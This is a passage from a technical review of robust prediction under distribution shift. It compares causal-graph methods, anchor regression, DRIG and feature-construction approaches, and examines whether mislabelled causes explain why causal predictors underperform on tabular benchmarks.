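|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.25 | 0.222 |
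| Stable blanket (both features) | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose someone controls the parent and has the odd goal of making the average squared prediction small. This person sets the parent to 1 against the parent-only predictor, which gives an error of 0.222, and to 0 against the stable blanket, which gives an error of 0.25.

If the graph wrongly treats a safe effect as unsafe, the stable blanket loses only accuracy. Overlooking a hidden confounder can have the same result. In the light tunnel, the partial graph probably lacked a confounder that influences all the sensors, so its stable blanket left out two useful sensors. Treating an unsafe effect as safe is the dangerous mistake, because the worst-case error may then have no limit. After deployment, people may start to base their choices on information they ignored before. This adds arrows to the graph, but the stable blanket changes only if that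 information is the target itself or comes from an unsafe effect.

### When using all the stable information is a mistake

Graph surgery can choose a worse predictor even when the graph is correct. Kühne and colleagues give an example, restated here in medical terms. The target Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a doctor orders a test, the result shows whether Y is at least 0. If nobody orders the test, the recorded result is a coin toss. The ordering policy depends on Y and may change, but the test always works the same way.

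Graph surgery can use the test result while ignoring why the doctor ordered the test. It predicts 0 for patients without a test, −1 after a low result and 0.5 after a high one. It could instead predict 0 for everyone.

| Ordering policy | Surgery with the test result | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: tests for 75% of patients with Y = ±1 and 25% with Y = 0 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Tests only for patients with Y = 0 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
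| No tests | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Surgery picks the predictor with the lowest error in the training domain, so it uses the test result, even though doing so gives a higher worst-case error. A prediction rule that is the same in every domain can still have an error that varies between domains, so choosing by training error doesn't minimise the worst-case error. Many analysts would still accept the choice here, because the worst-case error is only slightly higher and the gain under the training policy is large.

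Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had earlier given an example with the same graph in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*. They prove that using all the stable variables is the best choice among stable predictors if the target has no arrow into any stable variable downstream of its changeable effects. The test result violates this condition because it depends on both the patient's disease and the doctor's order.

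When the condition fails, their method estimates the worst-case error of each candidate predictor and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. To estimate this error, a neural network sets the changeable variables as a function of their own causes and is trained to maximise the predictor's error. In the testing example, the worst hospital policy is to test only patients with Y = 0, so the method would correctly choose to predict 0 for everyone. The graph implies that many sets of features have the same worst-case error, so the method doesn't need to try them all.

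Liu and colleagues tested the method on a score for the severity of Alzheimer's disease, with groups of patients as domains. Ranking the candidates by the method's estimates gave much the same order as ranking them by their largest error across the groups. Ranking by validation error, as graph surgery does, did not give that order.

The method learns the relevant parts of the graph from data, namely the changeable effects and what lies downstream of them. An undecided arrow elsewhere doesn't affect its check of the condition. The method assumes faithfulness and no hidden confounders, and it requires every changeable mechanism to have differed between at least two training domains. If the link from Y to C was the same in all of them, the method would treat C as stable.

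### A graph with undecided arrows

Graph surgery needs a complete graph, but discovery algorithms often leave some arrows undecided. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, extend the approach to such graphs:

1. The analyst pools the data from all domains, adds the domain as a variable, and runs a version of FCI in which nothing can cause the domain.
2. The graph shows which variables' mechanisms may have differed between the domains. The analyst decides which of these changes the predictor should withstand.
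3. For each set of features, the software checks whether it can calculate a predictor that withstands those changes in every graph still possible.
4. Among the predictors that qualify, it picks the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

Subbaswamy and Saria applied this to predicting deaths among 24,787 intensive-care patients in three hospitals. They used 17 real features and simulated another, the time of day of laboratory tests. Morning tests were associated with higher mortality at the first hospital and night tests at the third, while timing made no difference at the second.

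The algorithm linked ten variables to death but classified only age as a cause. It attributed the other nine links to hidden confounders. A predictor based on the parents in this graph would therefore have used only age.

The mechanisms of twelve variables might have differed between the hospitals. The researchers protected only against changes in the type of admission and the timing of tests, which reflect hospital routines. They reasoned that a change in a blood value such as bicarbonate could reflect a real difference in treatment, which ought to affect the predicted risk. The table gives the median c-statistics of models trained at the first hospital.

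| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against every possible change (7 features) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against the two chosen changes (13 features) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against every change hurt performance. The more selective model gained 0.01 and 0.02 over the all-feature model at the new hospitals and lost 0.05 at the first one, even though the researchers had built in a reversal that favoured it. They also learned the graph from all three hospitals' data, so both the graph and the choice of changes to protect against used data from the test hospitals. The result supports choosing carefully which changes to protect against, but it doesn't show that I-SPEC helps in a hospital that supplied no data.

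I-SPEC can handle undecided arrows and hidden confounders, but fewer predictors qualify when more graphs are possible. It can't correct a link that FCI wrongly removed or an arrow that FCI wrongly directed, because the true graph is then not among those it considers. It also works with a single dataset, but the analyst then has to specify which mechanisms can change, with no evidence from the data.

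### Comparing predictors across plausible graphs

Sometimes no useful predictor is stable in every plausible graph. An analyst can then calculate each predictor's error under each graph and look for a predictor whose error is acceptable under all of them.

In the linear example, with Gaussian noise, a chain from X through Y to C and the reverse chain fit the training data equally well. Suppose that whichever feature is the effect of Y may stop depending on Y, while its own noise stays the same.

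| Predictor | Training | X is the cause and C stops reflecting Y | C is the cause and X stops reflecting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| $2C/3$ | 0.67 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| $0.5X + 0.5C$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| $0.8X + 0.4C$ | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each single-feature predictor is the correct causal one under one graph and fails badly under the other. The full regression has a lower worst error than either. Weights of 0.8 and 0.4 reduce the worst error to 1.2, the lowest any weights can achieve here, and raise the training error by only 0.06. A third graph, in which X and C are both effects of Y, also fits the data. These errors are the same under that graph if only one of its links breaks.

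The calculation is reliable only if it uses the right list of graphs and changes. If X is the cause and $c$ can fall to −1, the weights of 0.8 and 0.4 give an error of 2.48, worse than the error of 2 from predicting Y's average for everyone.

Methods for partial transportability calculate such limits on a predictor's error in a new domain when the data and assumptions don't determine it exactly. Padh and colleagues (2025) bound causal effects over a set of plausible graphs. In the example, raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 if X is the cause and has no effect otherwise. Raising C by 1 raises Y by either 0.67 or 0, depending on the graph. The data alone can't narrow either range, but knowing that C was measured after Y would rule out any effect of C.

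### A rough graph as a guide

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) constructs new features, such as the ratio of two old ones, and uses a causal graph to guide the search without excluding any feature. It first runs NOTEARS to learn the graph, then sorts the features into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and everything else. Three software agents learn by trial and error which groups to draw from and how to combine the features. The agents earn a reward when a new feature improves validation performance, and a larger one if that feature uses supposed causes. They can still choose any group, so a useful feature that the graph misclassified can get into the model.

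The researchers tested CAFE on American census data. The table gives F1 scores for predictions in the new domain, averaged over the classes, with training-domain scores in brackets. GRFG is a similar system without a causal graph.

| Task and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.69 (0.81) | 0.63 (0.81) | 0.74 (0.80) |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.67 (0.81) | 0.39 (0.75) | 0.76 (0.80) |
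| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.60 (0.69) | 0.37 (0.76) | 0.72 (0.79) |

CAFE scored highest in every new domain, beating the original features by 0.05 to 0.12. GRFG scored lower than the original features all three times, so constructing features without a causal guide hurt performance here.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from causal information. On other datasets, Malarkkan and colleagues replaced the causal groups with random groups of the same size. Causal groups did 5–12% better than random ones, but groups based on correlation also beat the random ones, by 2–6%. NOTEARS depends on the units of the variables, and CAFE doesn't rescale the original features before running it, so recording income in thousands of dollars could change which features count as causes. The baselines also don't include a model restricted to the supposed direct causes, so the results can't show that a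 soft guide is better than a strict list.

Malarkkan and colleagues measured how errors in the graph affect performance. Performance fell from 0.798 when the graph had at most two mistakes to 0.728 when it had more than eight, which was still 2.4% better than with random groups. In a test on manufacturing data with a known graph, CAFE beat GRFG by 4.3% when one true parent was removed and by 1.2% when three were. When the researchers changed the target's own mechanism, CAFE kept its advantage for small and moderate changes but lost it for the largest. Unlike graph surgery, CAFE seems to get worse gradually as the graph does, but it has no worst-case guarantee even when the graph is correct.

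### No graph, but shifts of limited strength

Anchor regression and a newer method, DRIG, do not require a causal graph. They use differences between training domains to identify the directions in which the data tend to shift, and train the predictor to handle larger shifts in those directions.

In anchor regression, the variable that drives the shifts can be the domain. The penalty, with strength $k$, then applies to predictors that overestimate on average in some domains and underestimate in others.

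Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, introduce DRIG, which also uses differences in how much the variables vary. Let $L_e(b)$ be the mean squared error in domain $e$ of a linear predictor with weights $b$, and let $m(b)$ be the smallest of these errors. DRIG minimises

$$m(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \left(L_e(b) - m(b)\right),$$

where $\omega_e$ is the share of the data from domain $e$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the protection. At $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary regression in the domain with the smallest error. At $\gamma = 1$ it is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the solution for two domains approaches that of Causal Dantzig, which recovers the causal weights under further assumptions.

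Suppose the linear example has two training domains of equal size, with $c = 1$ in both, and the noise in C has variance 1 in one domain and 3 in the other. DRIG then gives C a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ and X a weight of $1 - 1/(2+\gamma)$.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on X | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

At $\gamma = 2$, the result is a compromise, $0.75X + 0.25C$. In general, these weights minimise the worst error over all domains in which the noise in C has a variance of at most $1 + \gamma$. Anchor regression would give C a weight of 0.33 for every $k$, because the average error is zero in both domains, so the method's penalty never applies. Shen and colleagues prove that the two methods are identical when domains differ only in their averages.

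Wrong causal arrows can't affect either method, because neither uses a causal graph. Both can still miss a shift that the training domains don't contain. If only the variance of X had differed between those domains, DRIG would have given C a weight of 0.5 for every $\gamma$, and the predictor would have had no protection against later changes in C. The theory behind DRIG also assumes that the causal weights are the same in every domain, so it gives no guarantee against a change in $c$, although the compromise happens to reduce the damage. In its basic form, DRIG needs one domain that is less disturbed than all the others. It allows hidden confounders and disturbances to the target, either of which can make invariant causal prediction fail.

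### Letting the data choose the kind of stability

Another option is to try several kinds of stability across domains and keep whichever the data support. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) does this with three candidate causal structures. If the features are effects of the target, their distribution given the target should be the same in every domain. If they are causes of the target, the distribution of the target given the features should be the same. If a hidden confounder affects both the target and some of its effects, the marginal distribution of the features should be the same.

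The method learns a summary of the features, measures how badly the summary violates each requirement, and puts most weight on the requirement that the summary can nearly satisfy while still predicting well. It therefore tolerates a wrong initial guess about the structure, provided the true structure is one of the three and the training domains differ in enough ways to distinguish between those structures. In the formal setup, one structure governs the whole dataset, which is a poor fit for most survey data and for the linear example, where one feature is a cause and the other an effect.

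Kühne and colleagues instead adapt an existing method that averages over sets of features. It tests each set for invariance across the training domains, drops the sets that fail or predict poorly, and averages the predictors that remain. One wrong test result therefore does less damage than in a method that relies on a single set. In the light tunnel, with three training domains and no graph, only one set passed both filters. It contained the colour settings and the two sensors that the partial graph's stable blanket had left out. For all but the smallest manipulations, the method tied for the lowest error with a predictor given that set in advance. But sets invariant in training may stop being invariant later, so this method too can miss a change that no training domain contained.

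### A comparison on bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues used the hourly bike rentals to compare graph surgery with methods that use no graph. They held out each of the eight seasons in two years of data in turn. They guessed a graph in which hidden factors related to time affect both weather and rentals, and marked temperature, humidity and wind speed as changeable. The table summarises the mean squared errors they report.

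| Method | Average error | Highest error | Seasons with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 33.9 | 47.7 | 1 (tied) |
| Anchor regression | 33.5 | 46.7 | 5 (1 tied) |
| Invariant set of features | 38.3 | 48.2 | 0 |
| Graph surgery | 34.7 | 54.8 | 3 |

In both years, the third and fourth seasons were the hardest for ordinary regression. Surgery had the lowest error in three of these four seasons, which the researchers attribute to its stability. In the other, the third season of the second year, it had the highest error of any method in any season, even though it is meant to limit worst-case error. The guessed graph may have been wrong, or a linear model may have fitted poorly. Anchor regression did slightly better than ordinary regression on average and in the worst season, but someone has to choose $k$, and a new domain could shift further than that choice allows.

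## Whether mislabelled causes explain the failure of causal predictors on 16 real tasks

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks in health, work, education, benefits and politics. In every task, models using all features did at least as well as models using only those labelled causal. Wrong labels could explain this. The researchers published every label, so anyone can check them.

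### How they chose the labels

A feature is on the strict causal list if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" list adds features that the target may also affect, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the target. For diabetes, the strict list has four features, and the wider list adds 13 more, such as income, body mass index, diet and exercise.

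The strict rule leaves out many causes. For income, it allows only age, sex, race and place of birth. It excludes education, occupation and working hours because income can also influence them. In seven of the 16 tasks, the strict causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

Nastl and Hardt say they probably mislabelled some features, and at least two labels look wrong. They list high blood pressure only as an effect of diabetes, although the drug trials described earlier show that it is also a cause. In another task, ASSISTments, the goal is to predict whether a student solves a problem in an online learning program on the first attempt. The causal list for this task includes the number of attempts the student made. A student who gets the answer right the first time has little reason to try again, so this number is largely an effect of the target.

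The 25 features in the diabetes data also omit age, an important cause, although the hypertension task, which uses the same survey, includes it. Relabelling the features cannot fix this omission.

### Changing the lists

To test whether mislabelling a single feature mattered, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time and retrained the models. ASSISTments was the only task where a shortened list beat the full set of features in the new domain. In 11 tasks they also added single features to the wider list, and accuracy in the new domain stayed similar or improved. They then drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, and again only ASSISTments had a subset that did significantly better than all features.

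Every subset that won in ASSISTments lacked the same feature, the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception isn't evidence for causal lists. Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs a lot between the training schools and the new ones, but they don't explain the result. Perhaps the models had seen too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), whose *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* is the source of 14 of the tasks, report that one tree-based model's accuracy fell from 94% in the training schools to 58% in the new ones.

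These checks would miss many combinations of mistakes. Single changes are suited to cases where at most one label is wrong, but if each of 25 labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of such a case is only 27%. The random subsets test several changes at once, but they cover few of the possibilities. The food stamps task has 28 features, which form about 268 million subsets, and 500 draws cover 0.0002% of them.

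The search is stronger than that percentage suggests, because many subsets are nearly equivalent. Suppose a good list for diabetes has to include the four strict causes and exclude the six labelled effects, while the other 15 features make no difference. If each feature has an even chance of being drawn, one subset in 1,024 qualifies, and 500 draws have a 39% chance of including at least one. That chance would be nearly 100% if only five features had to be correctly included or excluded, and 1.5% if 15 did.

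The search was nearly exhaustive in one task, predicting high lead levels in children's blood, because seven features have only 128 subsets. But accuracy on this task hardly differs between good and bad lists of features. Gardner and colleagues report the same accuracy for three different models, 97.1% in the training domain and 92% in the new one, presumably because each predicts a low level for nearly every child.

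### What discovery algorithms found in the same data

Nastl and Hardt also used algorithms to select the causes. ICP selected causal parents in one of the six tasks it could run on, PC in four of 14 and FCI in one of 14. The table compares the parents selected by PC with the researchers' own labels.

| Target | Parents according to PC | Nastl and Hardt's label |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | Presence and age of children | Arguably causal |
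| | Public health coverage | Neither cause nor effect |
| Income | Age | Causal |
| | Working hours, occupation | Arguably causal |
| | Insurance through an employer | Neither cause nor effect |
| Unemployment | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | Worked last week | Effect |
| Diabetes | High blood pressure | Effect |

Only one of PC's nine choices is on a strict list. PC clearly mislabels working last week as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt's main text describes this variable as the number of weeks worked in the past year, which would also be an effect. On diabetes, FCI made the same choice as PC, and the drug trials give that choice some support.

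Most of the runs returned no parents at all, but that is weak evidence against the labels. The researchers sorted each continuous variable into five bands before running PC and FCI so that they could use a single kind of independence test. People in the same band still differ, so holding a banded variable fixed doesn't remove all of its influence. ICP, by contrast, is too sensitive on large datasets. The income data had 121,154 rows, enough for a trivial difference between regions to make ICP reject every list, including a nearly perfect one.

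Another algorithm, DAS, was no more helpful in a quick trial on samples of 1,000 people. It found no causes of diabetes or income, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota.

### Whether the labelled causes are unstable

Machlanski and colleagues take unstable relations between the labelled causes and the target as a sign of wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. They looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks where using all features beat using the causal lists by the most. Nastl and Hardt had plotted a measure of "concept shift", a change in a feature's relation to the target, for each feature. Many features labelled causal had some of the largest shifts, while many non-causal features barely shifted.

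But the theory guarantees stability only when all the parents are held fixed together. In the earlier example $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$, the slope of a regression on X alone drops from 1.5 to 0.5 if the correlation between the two causes changes from 0.5 to −0.5, even though the list of causes is correct and Y's mechanism hasn't changed.

The plots don't measure a feature's relation to the target anyway. They use a distance that Gardner and colleagues compute as follows:

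1. Train a neural network on the training domain.
2. Feed it the features of people from each domain, and record the activity in one of its inner layers.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of recordings are.

None of these steps uses outcomes from the new domain, so the distance measures only how much people's features change. It would be zero if people's features stayed the same, even if more education began to raise the risk of diabetes instead of lowering it.

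Gardner and colleagues call the measure only an approximation. Across their tasks, it correlates at 0.99 with their measure of how much the features themselves shifted. That figure is due almost entirely to two intensive-care tasks with enormous values, but the rank correlation, calculated from the published values, is still 0.84.

The features that Machlanski and colleagues single out fit this explanation. In the income task, the new domain is New England, whose residents were naturally born in different places from people elsewhere. In the public coverage task, the domains are people with and without a disability, who differ almost by definition in their difficulties with vision and cognition. These features would have large values in the plots even if every label were right. Machlanski and colleagues may still be right about the labels, but the plots aren't evidence for it. Applying the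 invariance check described earlier to the whole causal list would be a better test.

### Whether these tasks could reveal a causal advantage

A causal predictor can outperform others only if the non-causal features become misleading enough. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that a benchmark can reveal this advantage when non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or lose enough of their signal. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Testing on X-rays taken before treatment would expose this mistake, but a test set with the same mix of treated and untreated patients as the training data would not.

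In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when models with higher accuracy in the training domain also have higher accuracy in the new one. They prove that this pattern disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions, but they find it in most of the popular benchmarks they examined. Those were mainly image collections, but Gardner and colleagues report the same pattern for their tables. The correlation between a model's average accuracy in the two kinds of domain was 0.83 for tasks with one training domain and 0.96 for tasks with several.

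However, a good average in a new domain can hide groups for which non-causal correlations do harm, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. The new domain in the diabetes task pools five racial categories, and a model could fail in one of them without much effect on its overall accuracy. The theory also concerns the worst of many possible domains, whereas the main comparison has only one accuracy figure per model for everything outside the training domain.

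Where several ways of splitting the data seemed reasonable, Gardner and colleagues chose the one that reduced the accuracy of tree-based models the most. But of their three measures of shift, only the change in how common the outcome was correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy (0.73). In the diabetes task, predicting "no" for everyone is 4.7 percentage points less accurate in the new domain because diabetes is more common there. A split can therefore cause a large drop in accuracy without making the target's effects misleading.

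Choosing only benchmarks where non-causal correlations break down would bias the comparison the opposite way, towards causal predictors. Someone who wants to predict diabetes in another population also needs to know how often such breakdowns happen. The 16 tasks suggest that they are uncommon, or small, when the domains are regions, racial groups or types of insurance.

### How much better labels could change

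Omitted causes explain much of the strict lists' poor performance. Adding the arguably causal features closed nearly all of the accuracy gap between the strict lists and all features in the decision-tree results given earlier. With this wider list, the drop in accuracy between domains was also indistinguishable from the drop with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. Many of the added features, such as education and occupation in the income task, are almost certainly real causes.

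Mislabelling is a weaker explanation for the failure of the wider lists to beat all features. Perfect labels would still only select a subset of the same features, and that subset could beat the full set only if the features it left out reduced accuracy in the new domain. Leaving out useless features can also help a little when data are limited. In all five tasks with labelled effects, adding those effects to the causal lists improved accuracy in the new domain. The effects alone, however, predicted no better in the training domain than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

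Some non-causal features were useful too. Accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when Nastl and Hardt removed the survey year from the income task or the hospital from the sepsis task. They suggest that the year reflects economic conditions and that hospitals serve patients with different risks. If so, these features are proxies for unrecorded causes, which fits the hidden-confounding explanation that Reddy and colleagues propose. Missing causes and stable non-causal features would then be overlapping explanations.

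Nastl and Hardt also offer a theoretical reason, arguing that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the best predictor in one is also the best in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when a region has more old people but the same risk at each age. It can fail if the outcome becomes more common among people with identical features.

The existing splits can't show whether non-causal features are reliably stable or the shifts were just too mild, but a different split of the same data might. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. In the diabetes task, health insurance is labelled as an effect, and the survey records which state each person lives in. Researchers could train on states where many people lack insurance and test on states where nearly everyone has it, so that being insured is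 only weakly related to a person's health. Weakening one feature may not change the ranking, so a better split would disturb several effects at once. If predictors using the wider causal list did best on that split, the original shifts were probably too mild to reveal their advantage. If predictors using all features still did best, causes missing from the data would be a more likely explanation.
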